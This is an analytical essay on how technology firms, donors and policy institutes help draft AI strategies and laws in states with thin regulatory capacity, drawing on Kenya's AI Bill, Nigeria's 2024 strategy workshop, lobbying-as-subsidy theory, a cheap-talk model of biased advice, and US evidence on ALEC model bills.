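# Industry-authored AI rules in states with limited regulatory capacity

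## Who writes AI rules where the state has few specialists

Governments regulate artificial intelligence through national strategies, statutes, ministerial regulations and guidelines. Large civil services mostly write these texts themselves and invite companies to comment. Ministries with few AI specialists often get help drafting them from aid agencies, policy institutes, United Nations bodies and the multinational technology firms whose products the rules would cover. A rule is industry-authored to the extent that its wording comes from firms in the industry it governs.

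It is usually hard to establish how much companies contributed to a state's AI rules. Pan African Review reports, for example, that Google, Meta and Microsoft supported the drafting of Nigeria's national AI strategy. "Supported" could mean that company staff wrote whole paragraphs or that a company paid for the meeting venue.

AI statutes are also very new. El Salvador's dates from February 2025 and Viet Nam's from December 2025, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025). Nobody can yet observe their effects over ten or twenty years, so evidence on the long-run effects of outside drafting has to come from older fields such as telecommunications, medicines and data protection.

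### What thin capacity looks like

Regulatory capacity is the staff, technical knowledge, money and legal powers a state has for writing rules and making firms follow them. A state can have one without the others. For example, a regulator may have the power to inspect an AI system but no staff who can understand the results. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes what public agencies need to use AI well, including people who can test a system before use and monitor it afterwards, and funding that continues after a strategy's launch. A regulator needs people with similar skills to examine systems that others built.

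Kenya has no AI regulator. The nearest equivalent is its Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, which launched a 12.6 billion shilling plan for 2025–2029, as reported in The Standard's *Data protection office launches Sh12.6 billion privacy plan*. At about 130 shillings to the dollar, that is a little under $100 million over the whole period. By comparison, a single data centre that Microsoft and the Emirati firm G42 planned in Kenya was priced at $1 billion, according to iAfrica. Even the smaller figure probably overstates the office's resources, since it is what the office hopes to spend, and its yearly budget may fall well short.

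In Uganda, the shortage extends beyond the regulator. The national data-protection office warned that only 10 percent of people in the country who handle personal information have specialised training, according to allAfrica's *Uganda Warns of Severe Data Protection Skills Shortage As Digital Transformation Accelerates* (2025). The office's director attributed the figure to a 2022 survey, so it is dated. It describes the national workforce rather than the regulator's own staff, but it gives an idea of the pool from which a regulator would have to recruit.

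African plans for AI exceed the resources available to carry them out. Turobov (2025), in *Strategic paradox*, examined 99 African Union policy documents and statements from 2017 to 2024 and found a confident AI agenda whose material basis does not yet exist. Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill appears to have the same problem. The Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) lists sixteen functions for a new AI Commissioner's office, from auditing systems to running literacy programmes, although the public register of high-risk systems is listed twice. The Commissioner would need a master's degree, ten years' experience in a relevant field and ten years in management.

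### From strategy to binding duty

A rule usually begins as a strategy, which sets priorities and may announce legislation. Strategies are a form of soft law, which also includes guidelines and codes that carry no penalty. Most visible AI governance in Africa is of this kind. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found "significant evidence of AI soft law" there, chiefly in national strategies and policies. In another example, Zimbabwe's cabinet approved a charter of ethical principles in November 2026 to guide the country's 2026–2030 strategy (Whitehead, 2026, *Zimbabwe’s Cabinet Approves National AI Charter*).

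Kenya shows the later stages. It launched its AI strategy in March 2025. That June, the National Assembly adopted a motion asking the government for a regulatory framework, but the motion put no duty on any company. Senator Karen Nyamu's AI Bill followed in February 2026. Capital FM's *Kenya moves to regulate AI, but who will call the shots?* (2026) pointed out that by August the country had a strategy, a proposed law and a draft policy on AI and other emerging technologies.

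The bill is the first of these texts to include a safety requirement, meaning a duty to prevent or limit harm. The duty would bind only once the bill became an Act. Anyone supplying or deploying a high-risk system would first have to assess its risks and its effect on human rights. Skipping the risk assessment could bring a fine of up to five million shillings, two years in prison, or both.

The bill would leave much of its content to later regulations and guidelines. A minister, the Cabinet Secretary, would make regulations on how to sort systems by risk, what form an assessment takes and which decisions need a human who can override the machine. Regulations could also set exceptions to the ban on systems of "unacceptable risk". The Commissioner would then write guidelines on security and bias. Guidelines are normally not legally binding, but under this bill a person who caused harm by breaking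 the published ethical guidelines would commit an offence.

Prabhakar and colleagues write that a statute "can create a duty but leave its operation to later rules". An outsider who wants a lighter duty therefore has several chances to get one, and the later rules probably attract less public attention than the bill did. Influence can also begin before there is a bill. Telecompaper's *Malawi drafts AI Bill* reports that the country's ICT minister described the strategy his government is drafting as groundwork for an AI law. Anyone who helps with such a strategy may also be helping with the law, a year or two in advance.

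### The outside helpers and what they want

Technology firms want customers, and rules that their existing products already satisfy. The Kenyan data centre stalled, iAfrica reports, after the government held back from committing to the computing purchases that Microsoft and G42 demanded. Training officials is a gentler way to pursue these aims. *The African Union Turns to Google on AI as Global Investment Accelerates*, TechTrendsKE's analysis of a partnership under which Google trains public officials, argues that the officials being trained write procurement rules and set compliance thresholds. Contracts run for three to five years and renewals tend to favour the incumbent, so officials' familiarity with one vendor's tools is worth money to that vendor. This argument is based on incentives and does not identify a rule that the training changed.

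Trade associations argue on behalf of many firms, often in public. Consultancies sell drafting services and want to finish the document and win the next contract.

Policy institutes bring their own views on AI when they help governments write strategies. The Tony Blair Institute, founded by the former British prime minister, gave technical assistance on Zambia's November 2024 strategy. The institute's *Governing in the Age of AI* calls on African governments to embrace the technology "not as an option but as a fundamental necessity". An adviser who believes that will tend to see delay as the main danger. ECDPM, a European think tank, names the World Economic Forum and The Future Society among the outside collaborators on earlier African strategies.

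Donor agencies want development results, and their governments have their own firms and standards to promote. Finland and a programme of the American aid agency USAID contributed to Zambia's strategy. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa* describes a Nairobi workshop that French and British aid bodies organised with the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, for senior officials from 12 African countries. United Nations bodies want governments to adopt UN instruments. Kenya's strategy builds on a readiness assessment by UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, and Zambia's commits the country to UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics.

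The Global Center on AI Governance, which describes both strategies, asks whose priorities guide Africa's AI future when international actors help draft the rules. Its analysis drew on research supported by Canadian and British development money. Almost all work in this field, including critical work, has outside funding.

### Four degrees of involvement

An outsider can shape a text to four different degrees, and each leaves its own kind of trace.

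- Supplied the wording: the outsider wrote sentences that officials then adopted. Proof would be an earlier, dated document from the outsider with the same sentences in it, or the correspondence that delivered them.
- Co-drafted: the outsider's staff and the officials wrote together. A contract, terms of reference or minutes that name the drafting team would settle it.
- Commented on a draft: officials wrote and the outsider responded. Written submissions and hearing records establish the comment. Only a comparison of the drafts before and after can suggest that it had any effect.
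- Sponsored the process: the outsider paid for workshops, travel, research or a consultant. Grant records, event programmes and acknowledgements show this, and they prove nothing about the words.

Published records seldom show involvement at the top of that list. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* acknowledges individual contributors from UNESCO, the African Development Bank and other bodies, and thanks UNESCO for "technical support". This is good evidence that they participated, but it is consistent with any of the four degrees. The phrase "technical assistance" in Zambia's case is just as ambiguous. Gabon's case is a little clearer. *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that government officials and development partners reviewed the draft strategy together, which places the partners at commenting or above.

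Matching text can also mislead, because a company's proposal and a national bill that share a phrase may both have taken it from the European Union's AI Act. The law scholars Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u observe in allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026) that the Kenyan and Ethiopian bills both adopt the EU's approach, which sorts AI systems by risk and bans the riskiest. Proof that a bill copied a company's proposal must therefore include the order in which the documents appeared.

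### Consultation, capture and the case for letting firms in

In ordinary consultation, officials publish a draft, anyone may respond, the responses go on record, and officials write the final text. Kenya's Senate invited comments on the AI Bill by post and email. The bill would create an advisory committee to review proposed guidelines and regulations, with seats for ministries, counties, ethics experts and civil society but none reserved for companies.

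Regulatory capture is a lasting shift of rules or their enforcement away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, caused by that industry. A finding of capture needs evidence for each part of that definition. Pan African Review says that lobbying by OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Google led Brazil's government to remove content-recommendation algorithms from the high-risk category in its AI legislation, and warns that African states with less capacity face a greater risk. If the account is right, it is evidence of influence over one clause, but not that the change harmed the public or will last. The Inter-Parliamentary Union still lists the Brazilian text as a bill.

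An outcome that industry likes does not establish regulatory capture either. Ngugi (2026) reported in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* that the Kenyan Senate's ICT committee turned against the AI Bill in October 2026 because it thought the fines, criminal liability and compliance duties would drive local developers out of a young market. Large foreign firms might welcome that decision, but Ngugi does not report that they asked for it.

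The committee's worry is part of a reasonable argument for involving companies. Developers know which tests are feasible, what records a system keeps and what a duty would cost. Officials who lack that knowledge may write rules that nobody can follow, or that apply to the wrong people. Nyongesa (2026), in *Inside Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill*, warned that a student who uses AI to write code could fall under regulations meant for billion-dollar companies. Ngugi concedes the point, noting that Kenya's AI sector consists largely of startups that adapt open-source tools for farming, health care or lending, with thin margins and no compliance department. Yilma and Mutung'u, who are critical of corporate influence, add that laws designed for mature markets and well-resourced regulators work poorly in places with neither. They want legislators to begin by asking how technology companies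 deploy AI on the continent, and the companies have much of the information needed to answer that question.

These are strong reasons to think officials need information from firms, but weaker reasons to let firms write the rules, especially when those firms are multinationals. A duty that a global company can handle with its existing legal staff could put a Nairobi startup out of business, so the global company's "industry knowledge" may be a poor guide to what the startup can manage.

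### The position in late 2026

More than a dozen African states have adopted some form of national AI policy since Mauritius published the first strategy in 2018, by Yilma and Mutung'u's count. Most African countries still have none, according to the OECD. Statutes are rarer, and the clearest examples from lower- and middle-income countries are in Latin America and Asia.

In an unusual case, South Africa's government published a draft national policy for consultation and then withdrew it over AI hallucinations, meaning material that an AI system had made up, according to Tech Hive Advisory's *Bimonthly Update on Privacy in Africa (March & April 2026)* (2026). Short-staffed drafters can evidently get ready-made wording from AI systems as well as from companies and donors.

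| Country | Stage | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | Statute promoting AI; stricter bills pending | July 2023 | Inter-Parliamentary Union |
| El Salvador | Statute promoting AI | February 2025 | Inter-Parliamentary Union |
| Kazakhstan | Comprehensive law through both chambers | October 2025 | Inter-Parliamentary Union |
| Viet Nam | Law on Artificial Intelligence | December 2025 | Inter-Parliamentary Union |
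| Uzbekistan | Bill through the lower chamber, then before the Senate | August 2025 | Inter-Parliamentary Union |
| Egypt | Bill in committee | Introduced June 2024 | Inter-Parliamentary Union |
| Nigeria | Combined bill at second reading | December 2024 | Inter-Parliamentary Union |
| Ethiopia | Draft law before the legislature | By June 2026 | Yilma and Mutung'u |
| Kenya | Strategy; bill in the Senate | March 2025; February 2026 | Global Center on AI Governance; Parliament of Kenya |
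| Malawi | Strategy in drafting; minister's target for a bill | Before December 2026 | Telecompaper |
| Zambia | Strategy for 2024–2026 | November 2024 | Global Center on AI Governance |
| Ghana | Strategy | March–April 2026 | Tech Hive Advisory |
| Zimbabwe | Strategy; ethical charter | March–April 2026; November 2026 | Tech Hive Advisory; Whitehead |
| Gabon | Draft strategy for 2026–2030 near completion | November 2026 | Whitehead |

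Kenya's entry may soon need changing because a Senate committee has recommended that the chamber not proceed with the AI bill and wait for a national policy before legislating on AI (Whitehead, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, 4 December 2026). If senators agree, Kenya will return to soft law, and the next text outsiders could help write will be the policy on AI and emerging technologies, on which the government began consulting in the spring.

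## Why understaffed drafters accept wording from firms

An official can accept a paragraph from a company without being corrupt or naive. The company has two things that a small ministry lacks: people with time to write, and knowledge of the technology. Political scientists have mostly studied the free labour that companies provide, and economists have mostly studied the bias in what companies tell officials. In both literatures, an honest official often has good reason to accept the company's help.

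### Free labour for officials who already agree

Lobbyists spend most of their effort on politicians who already support them. This doesn't fit well with either of the ways researchers used to explain lobbying, as a trade of campaign money for votes or as persuasion. The price of votes also looks oddly low for a trade. One study of the 1985 US farm bill found that farm groups were winning votes with only $180 in extra contributions.

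*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) proposes that lobbying works as a subsidy of free research, wording and staff time, which an interest group gives to officials who lack them. The subsidy doesn't change the officials' opinions, but it lets them get more done. The theory starts from five premises about the US Congress: changing a policy takes work, legislators have little time and few staff, they care about several policies at once, they care about some more than others, and lobbyists specialise. A legislator who wants cleaner air but has ten other things to do will do more about it if somebody else drafts the amendment.

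How a lobbyist's help affects a legislator's office depends on the kind of help. If a lobbyist supplies material for a speech the legislator was already going to give, the staff save an afternoon and can use it to work on another issue, such as farm prices. If the lobbyist proposes an amendment, an aide has to drop other work to develop it with the lobbyist. Hall and Deardorff think this second case is the usual one, and they compare it to a matching grant, where the recipient must put in some of its own money to get the donor's. The office does more work on the lobbyist's issue and may do less on everything else.

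A ministry's agenda could shift in the same way, without any official changing their mind. Suppose a digital ministry has three lawyers, and a firm offers to help with a bill promoting AI, but nobody offers to help with a bill on incident reporting. The promotion bill will probably come first.

Hall and Deardorff predict that lobbyists will concentrate on their strongest allies, especially those with the power to advance a text, such as committee chairs. Opponents get no help, and undecided legislators get attention mainly before a close public vote. Charities and think tanks with no campaign money still get access because their research is useful, and the same could be true of the policy institutes that help governments write AI strategies. Legislators also contact friendly lobbyists, so a company that helped with a text may not have made the first approach.

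Such an exchange can happen without anyone breaking a rule. The legislator feels helped rather than pressured, and works for a cause he or she believes in. But groups with money can supply more help, so their causes advance further. Hall and Deardorff call this a paradox: "Representation is compromised without individual representatives being compromised."

The theory is about elected politicians in a rich country, so applying it to civil servants elsewhere is an extrapolation. If anything, its premises about scarce time and specialist lobbyists seem more likely to hold in a ministry with hardly any AI specialists. The subsidy can also continue after a statute passes. Hall and Miler (2008) argued that lobbyists also subsidise US legislators who contest the decisions of government agencies. A member of parliament briefed by lobbyists may therefore challenge a regulator that writes a strict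 guideline.

Hall and Deardorff could mostly set deception aside because a lobbyist has no reason to mislead someone who wants the same thing. They concede that deception may become a problem again when allies share an objective but disagree about the policy for reaching it. Such disagreements can easily arise over AI rules. For example, a health minister and a software company may both want AI in hospitals but differ over how much testing a diagnostic system needs first.

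### Advice from an expert with an interest

The standard economic model of this situation comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). An expert sends a message to a less informed decision-maker, whose decision affects them both. Crawford and Sobel proved that if the two want somewhat different outcomes, the expert will in effect report only a range that contains the truth, even when the expert knows it exactly.

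A worked example shows why understaffed drafters accept wording from firms. It uses the version of the model in Ottaviani's *The Economics of Advice* (2000), but replaces the financial adviser who earns commission with a technology firm and the client with a ministry.

The ministry has to decide how strict a testing duty should be, on a scale from 0 to 1. The right level depends on technical facts, such as how often systems fail and which failures a test would catch. The ministry knows none of these facts and considers every level equally likely to be right. The firm knows the right level and wants the rule to be 0.2 lower. The ministry's loss is the square of the distance between the rule and the right level, so doubling the error from 0.2 to 0.4 quadruples the loss.

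With no help, the ministry's best guess is the middle of the scale, 0.5. Its expected squared error is then the variance of a uniform distribution, 1/12, or about 0.083.

Now suppose that the ministry asks the firm for a number but writes the rule itself. If it believed the number, the firm would name a level 0.2 too low. If it added 0.2 to correct for this, the firm would go lower still. No exact figure can be credible, but a vague statement can. The firm can say either "strict" or "not so strict", with some cut-off c between them:

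- On hearing "not so strict", the ministry knows that the right level is between 0 and c, and picks the middle, c/2.
- On hearing "strict", it knows that the right level is between c and 1, and picks (1 + c)/2.
- The firm is truthful only if it has no reason to shift the cut-off. When the right level is exactly c, the firm wants c − 0.2, and this must lie halfway between the ministry's two choices.
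- The halfway point is 1/4 + c/2. Setting c − 0.2 equal to it gives c = 0.9.

So the top tenth of cases are the only ones in which the firm admits that a strict rule is right. The ministry sets 0.95 when it hears "strict" and 0.45 otherwise. The case falls in a range of width w with probability w, and the average squared error there is w²/12, so the range contributes w³/12 to the total. The total for the two ranges is (0.729 + 0.001)/12, or about 0.061, so the firm's advice has helped only a little.

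Finally, the ministry could adopt the firm's text. The firm uses everything it knows and always writes a rule 0.2 below the right level. (When the right level is under 0.2, the rule's strictness is below zero, which can be read as removing protection people already had.) The squared error is 0.2², or 0.04, less than half the squared error from guessing. The ministry does better by adopting a text it knows to be slanted than by discounting the firm's advice and writing its own.

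It could do better by setting a limit. Ottaviani, drawing on earlier work by Holmström, gives the best limit for this example. Reversed for a firm that wants weaker rules, the limit is a floor of 0.2, and the firm may write any rule at or above it. This reduces the error to about 0.029.

| What the ministry does | Average strictness of the rule | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses alone | 0.50 | 0.083 |
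| Hears the firm, discounts the advice and writes the rule | 0.50 | 0.061 |
| Adopts the firm's text | 0.30 | 0.040 |
| Lets the firm write any rule at or above 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.029 |

The right level averages 0.5, so the gain in accuracy comes with a rule that is too weak on average.

Whether the ministry gains by adopting the firm's text depends on how far apart the two sides are. Once the gap reaches 0.25, the cut-off reaches the top of the scale and the ministry can no longer believe anything the firm says. Letting the firm write the rule is still better than guessing until the gap reaches about 0.29, where its square equals 1/12.

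Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found the same pattern more generally. Handing control to a better-informed agent beats asking for advice as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. Expertise inside the ministry reduces that uncertainty, so it can make the firm's text the worse choice. If one good engineer could narrow the right level to a band half as wide as the full scale, guessing within that band would have an expected error of about 0.021, compared with 0.04 for the firm's text.

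Dessein also found that keeping a right of veto usually leaves the decision-maker worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. The likely reason is that a firm that fears a veto writes what will pass, and so puts less of its knowledge into the text. A ministry therefore can't assume that it is safe to let a firm draft just because it can reject the result. In some cases it is best to give control to an intermediary. A consultancy or a donor's adviser might fill that role, provided that its views lie between the ministry's and the firm's.

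### When the firm's text is a bad bargain

The case for adopting the firm's text depends on conditions that a ministry can rarely check, including that the firm knows the right answer. Developers know a lot about how their systems fail in testing, but perhaps little about how a district hospital in Malawi would use them. If the firm is unsure, the expected loss from adopting its text is 0.04 plus the firm's remaining uncertainty, measured as variance. In the example, the firm would have to remove at least 48 percent of the ministry's uncertainty for its text to beat a guess.

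The drafter in the model also wants the right rule and knows how large the firm's bias is. A minister who needs a law to announce before an election may accept the firm's text however large that bias is, and so may an official who hopes to work for the company. A ministry's decision to accept a firm's wording is therefore poor evidence that the decision served the public.

Squared error treats a rule that is too lax as no worse than one that is equally too strict, which many people would reject for safety requirements. If errors on the lax side do more than about 3.6 times as much harm as equal errors on the strict side, the ministry in the example should refuse the firm's text and guess, setting its own rule at about 0.65 to be careful. The case for letting the firm write the rule weakens as the potential harm from a lax rule grows, whatever the size of the gap, though the exact multiple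 is sensitive to it.

The arithmetic changes again when a firm writes a model law, a text meant for many legislatures to adopt with small changes. Some governments will copy it and others will correct for its slant, and the firm may not know which will do which. Ottaviani analysed a similar problem, in which an adviser has both shrewd and trusting investors as clients. In his equilibrium, the adviser exaggerates more because the shrewd clients discount the advice, and this harms the trusting ones. If half the governments corrected for the slant, a firm that wanted rules 0.2 below the right level would write a text 0.4 below it. Governments that copied the text would have a squared error of 0.16, nearly twice what they would have by guessing alone.

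With these numbers, copying becomes worse than guessing once roughly three in ten recipients correct for the slant. In this model, an understaffed ministry should be more worried, rather than reassured, when better-staffed governments have received the same draft, unless it can see what those governments changed.

The model also assumes that the ministry can write its own rule without any effort, which is unrealistic where three lawyers cover all of digital policy. Accounting for the lawyers' time makes the firm's text more attractive, so officials are more likely to accept it even when the gap between the ministry's interests and the firm's is too wide.

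### Business-written bills in US states

The best statistical evidence on whether thin staffing leads lawmakers to use business-written text comes from the United States. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) brings companies and conservative state legislators together to write model bills. *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) reports that legislators pay $50 a year to belong and companies pay between $7,000 and $25,000. ALEC also answers legislators' research questions, supplies expert witnesses and invites legislators to conferences, often at corporate members' expense.

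ALEC's own senior director of policy said that companies, lawyers and other outside sources wrote most of the bills, but a reader of the finished statute might not notice their involvement. Tommy Thompson, a Wisconsin legislator who later became governor, recalled that he would take ALEC's ideas home, "disguise them a little bit, and declare that 'It's mine.'"

Hertel-Fernandez obtained a leaked internal ALEC document listing the model bills that states enacted in 1995. States enacted 231, with a median of three per state and a maximum of 21, in Virginia. He matched these enactments to a survey in which state legislators reported how they spent their time. The analysis covers 49 states because Kentucky's legislature did not sit that year.

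States whose legislators had less time for policy enacted more ALEC bills. The statistical model predicts about 14 bills where legislators spent the least time on policy, compared with campaigning and constituents' problems, and about two where they spent the most, but this difference is significant only at the 10 percent level. The model also predicts nearly three more bills in a state where legislators were one standard deviation more distracted than average, a result with stronger statistical support. States that spent more on legislative staff and services tended to enact fewer ALEC bills.

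The predicted number of ALEC bills was also higher in conservative states, at eight in the most conservative and three in the most liberal. Hertel-Fernandez argues that low capacity and conservative views reinforce each other, since moving from the best-resourced legislature to the worst adds 11 predicted bills in the most conservative state and three in the most liberal. The regression supports this less well than the predicted counts suggest. The interaction coefficient is 0.008 with a standard error of 0.049, and in this kind of model the same proportional change adds more bills where the starting count is higher. It is safer to conclude only that each factor predicts more ALEC bills.

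Individual legislators show a similar pattern. For 1,236 legislators in ten states, Hertel-Fernandez calculated the share of bills each introduced or sponsored that matched an ALEC model. He used committee leadership as a rough measure of access to staff and expertise. Members with no leadership post relied on ALEC for a predicted 17 percent of their bills, compared with 7 percent for members with three or more posts. He compared legislators within the same state, so differences between state governments cannot explain the gap. The result also held for bills that became law, which makes it unlikely that legislators were only making symbolic gestures to business.

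Some legislators described the problem in similar terms. Gene Whisnant, a part-time representative in Oregon, called ALEC "a great resource". His staff was his wife, who worked half-time, and an aide who worked three days a week outside the session. Patrick Hope, a progressive in Virginia, thought some of his allies had sponsored ALEC bills without understanding them. "We don't know what we don't know," he said. About 36 percent of the non-Republicans in the ten states had introduced or sponsored at least one ALEC bill.

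Hall and Deardorff's theory doesn't fit Hope's colleagues well, because they were not natural allies of the group whose text they used. They look more like the trusting clients in Ottaviani's model.

Hertel-Fernandez says that the statistics cannot establish whether the same legislators would have rejected ALEC's bills if they had had more staff. Establishing that would require a change in staffing that happened for reasons unrelated to politics. States that keep their legislatures small may also have voters who like business-friendly laws, and controlling for ideology may not fully remove that difference. His interviews and archival evidence make the causal explanation plausible but do not settle it.

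The data come from ALEC, which had reasons to exaggerate its success. But the document was for internal use, and the researcher could match nearly all the listed proposals to real legislation in the ten states he checked. The data also cover only 1995. States' enactments that year correlate with those in 2009 at 0.43 and with those in 2008 at only 0.21, so some of the ranking was probably particular to 1995.

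### How common and how harmful such bills are

Even if understaffed legislators use more model bills, most of the bills they pass may come from other sources. *Model Bills, State Imitation, and the Political Safeguards of Federalism* (2022) compared the text of over 2,400 state bills with more than 1,000 model bills and found that legislators were more likely to write a bill in-house or take it from another state than to use a model. The study concludes that special interests can sometimes exploit state legislatures, but that this is "far from the norm".

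The two findings are compatible. Hertel-Fernandez measured where business-written bills were more common, and the later study measured how they compared with other sources of text. The later study also sampled only bills challenging 12 national policies. Legislators probably have strong views on such bills and may be keener to write their own. They could be less interested in a technical rule about testing software and borrow more of its wording, though neither study tested that.

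ALEC's own figures are also a reason for some caution about its power. Legislators introduced its model bills 826 times in 2009 and enacted them 115 times, so about six in seven failed.

In *Corporate influence, conservative “model bills,” and state economic outcomes*, Biolsi and Leguizamón (2025) examined the economic effects of enacting ALEC bills at high rates, allowing for the possibility that ALEC had targeted the states that did so. They found no effect on economic output, a possible fall in employment and a rise in wages. Poverty and inequality increased. State revenue and spending also rose, which is unexpected for a programme of tax cuts and smaller government.

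This is evidence against the claim that business-written laws produce enough growth to justify them. It is weaker evidence about whether it matters who writes the laws, because ALEC's bills cover unions, prisons, taxes and much else. The results might have been the same if legislators had written the same policies themselves. It also doesn't measure safety, the main concern with AI rules.

### From US states to national governments

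Of the conditions in US states, the shortage of time and expertise applies most easily elsewhere. Hertel-Fernandez expected less of this kind of lobbying in the US Congress than in the states, because Congress has more staff. In *Understaffed state Legislatures can give business the opportunity to gain an upper hand* (2014), he notes that in 16 states legislators spent only about half their time on the job, earned barely $20,000 a year and had very little staff support. His argument depends on capacity, not the level of government, so a national ministry with two AI specialists may resemble a state legislature more than Congress.

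Sympathy for business may also matter in these countries, though in a different form. Whatever its politics, a government trying to attract a data centre could be as receptive to a technology firm's draft as a conservative legislator was to ALEC's. Hertel-Fernandez also expects the strategy to work best where groups with opposing views are weak or absent. The strength of those groups will vary a great deal between countries and would have to be checked in each one.

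Nobody has counted company-supplied clauses in national AI laws the way Hertel-Fernandez counted ALEC bills, so the prediction of 14 bills against two has no equivalent for a country writing its first AI statute. Instead of using a model bill, a US state legislator can borrow from 49 other states under the same national constitution, and the 2022 study suggests that such borrowing is more common. A country that is among the first in its region to legislate on AI has fewer neighbours to copy. It can borrow from the EU's AI Act, but that law is designed for regulators with far more staff.

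In the US, federal law also limits some of the damage a poor state law can do, but national AI laws in most countries have no comparable law above them.

ALEC needed a majority of legislators to vote for each bill. Much of an AI law's content may instead come from regulations that a ministry writes and a minister signs, as in Kenya's bill. If Hall and Deardorff are right that lobbyists favour the allies who can do most with their help, a firm would do better to offer its time to the few officials writing those regulations than to lobby a whole parliament.

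## How companies enter the drafting of AI rules

Nigeria has published an unusually full record of how it wrote its national AI strategy, including the workshop's sponsors, an early draft and a list of 151 contributors. Readers can use these documents to check the basis for Pan African Review's statement that Google, Meta and Microsoft supported the drafting. Companies can also take part in drafting in other ways, but the evidence for most of these is weaker.

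### Nigeria's workshop

The Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy (FMCIDE) produced a draft AI strategy at a workshop held from 15 to 18 April 2024. The closing press release, FMCIDE's *Dr. Tijani Wraps Up Artificial Intelligence Strategy Workshop* (2024), names eleven supporters: Google, Meta and Microsoft, the philanthropic foundation Luminate, two UN agencies and five Nigerian state bodies. It does not specify what each supporter provided or how much.

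Sponsoring the process is the lowest of the four degrees of involvement, but companies also sent staff. More than 120 people from research, technology companies and civil society attended. They split into eight groups, according to the method described in FMCIDE's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024* (2024), an August 2024 draft. Each group set goals, chose initiatives, proposed a timeline and presented the results to the others for comment. Company employees could therefore shape the content before any public draft existed. Their role was closer to co-drafting than to commenting, although nothing shows that a company employee wrote a particular sentence.

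One of the workshop's eight groups dealt with safety and regulation. The draft explains how the other groups' results fed into the strategy's five pillars, but this group appears only in the accompanying diagram. The most likely reason is haste, since the draft's implementation chapter also has four headings with no text under them. Still, a reader cannot tell what the safety group proposed or whether the drafters left anything out.

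At the workshop's closing dinner, the minister, Bosun Tijani, announced three company commitments. The American network-equipment maker Cisco would support training at the state's AI centre, 21st Century Technologies was investing over $2 million in graphics processors for a national computing pilot, and Awarri, an AI company, would build a Nigerian large language model with the national IT agency. The strategy's list of contributors includes 21st Century Technologies and Awarri, neither of which is among the multinationals that its critics usually name.

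### Who the 151 contributors were

The list is at the end of the final text, NCAIR's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which takes its short name from the state's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics. Some of the affiliations are:

| Affiliation | Entries |
|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes, Nigerian and foreign | About 50 |
| Amazon, Google, Huawei, Meta and Microsoft | 22 |
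| Nigerian federal ministries and agencies | 12 |
| Data Science Nigeria | 9 |
| UNESCO and the UN Development Programme | 6 |
| Awarri | 4 |
| Luminate | 2 |

The five multinationals have about 15 percent of the entries, and the federal government has about 8 percent. Counting LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, would raise the companies' total to 23 entries, and counting a state-owned power company would raise the government's to 13. Huawei has seven entries, although the press release does not name it as a supporter of the workshop. Meta and Microsoft have five each, Amazon has three, and Google, which attracts much of the criticism, has two.

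Of the twelve government entries, six come from the statistics bureau and the national IT agency, one from the data-protection regulator, and one from the communications ministry. The ministry's figure is probably misleading, because officials who ran the process may not have listed themselves as contributors. The strategy separately credits Tijani for "conceptualisation" and Olubunmi Ajala, the head of NCAIR, for "modelling".

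The list's heading covers both the consultation and the contributors, and the list records no roles, working groups or hours, so it does not distinguish someone who wrote a chapter from someone who attended for an afternoon. An employer's name also does not show that a person was speaking for that employer. The ministry had set out to recruit leading AI researchers of Nigerian descent from around the world, and some of the company staff may have taken part in that capacity.

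Some people on the list are also critics. Fola Adeleke is listed for the Global Center on AI Governance, which has questioned the role of outside helpers in African AI policy. Chukwuyere Izuogu is listed for the law firm Streamsowers & Köhn. In *Making AI Accountable Data Protection Pathways In Nigeria's National AI Strategy*, a lawyer of the same name and firm (Izuogu, 2026) complains that the strategy does not explain in enough detail how existing data-protection duties apply to AI. If he is the same man, contributing did not get him the text he wanted, and the companies may not have got the text they wanted either.

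Data Science Nigeria, which trains people in AI and does research, is the organisation most likely to have done much of the writing. The last eight entries on the list are all from there, and its founder, Olubayo Adekanmbi, appears twice. In the acknowledgements to the August 2024 draft, the ministry thanks it, along with Lagos Business School and three state bodies, for helping to produce the strategy. Data Science Nigeria seems to have acted as a secretariat, though neither document describes it as one.

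### How far Google's report shaped the text

Just Security's *Africa's AI Strategies Cannot Say No* criticizes the Nigerian strategy for describing itself as "consistent with" and "guided" by a Google report. It also objects that Google, Meta and Microsoft co-created the workshop, and that companies in effect co-authored the framework that will govern them.

Google's report *AI Sprinters* advises developing countries on how to gain from AI. Its first recommendation is "100% adoption of cloud-first policies", under which public bodies rent computing power and storage from a cloud provider by default instead of buying their own machines. Google sells cloud services, so it has a commercial interest in this recommendation. The other recommendations, listed in Google's *Our new report on AI's opportunity for developing countries* and repeated in the Nigerian draft, concern national skills programmes,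 modern data systems and regulation that enables AI.

The relevant passage in FMCIDE's 2024 draft is a single paragraph in the introduction. It says that a strategy should rest on a national vision that fits the country's priorities, and that this is consistent with Google's position. "Consistent with" refers only to this commonplace point about national vision, so the critics are wrong to apply it to the whole strategy. But they are right about the rest of the paragraph, which lists all four recommendations and concludes that they will help every nation set its priorities and "thus guide the Nigerian AI strategy". That is a strange sentence for a government to endorse. Just Security reports that the language is still in the version launched in 2025.

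The recommendation most useful to Google did not become policy. The 2024 draft mentions cloud-first in its introduction, but none of its initiatives is a cloud-first rule. The infrastructure pillar instead includes national high-performance computing centres and a preference for hardware and software made in Nigeria, to reduce dependence on foreign technology. One intended outcome is less dependence on "virtual AI environments", which probably means rented remote systems.

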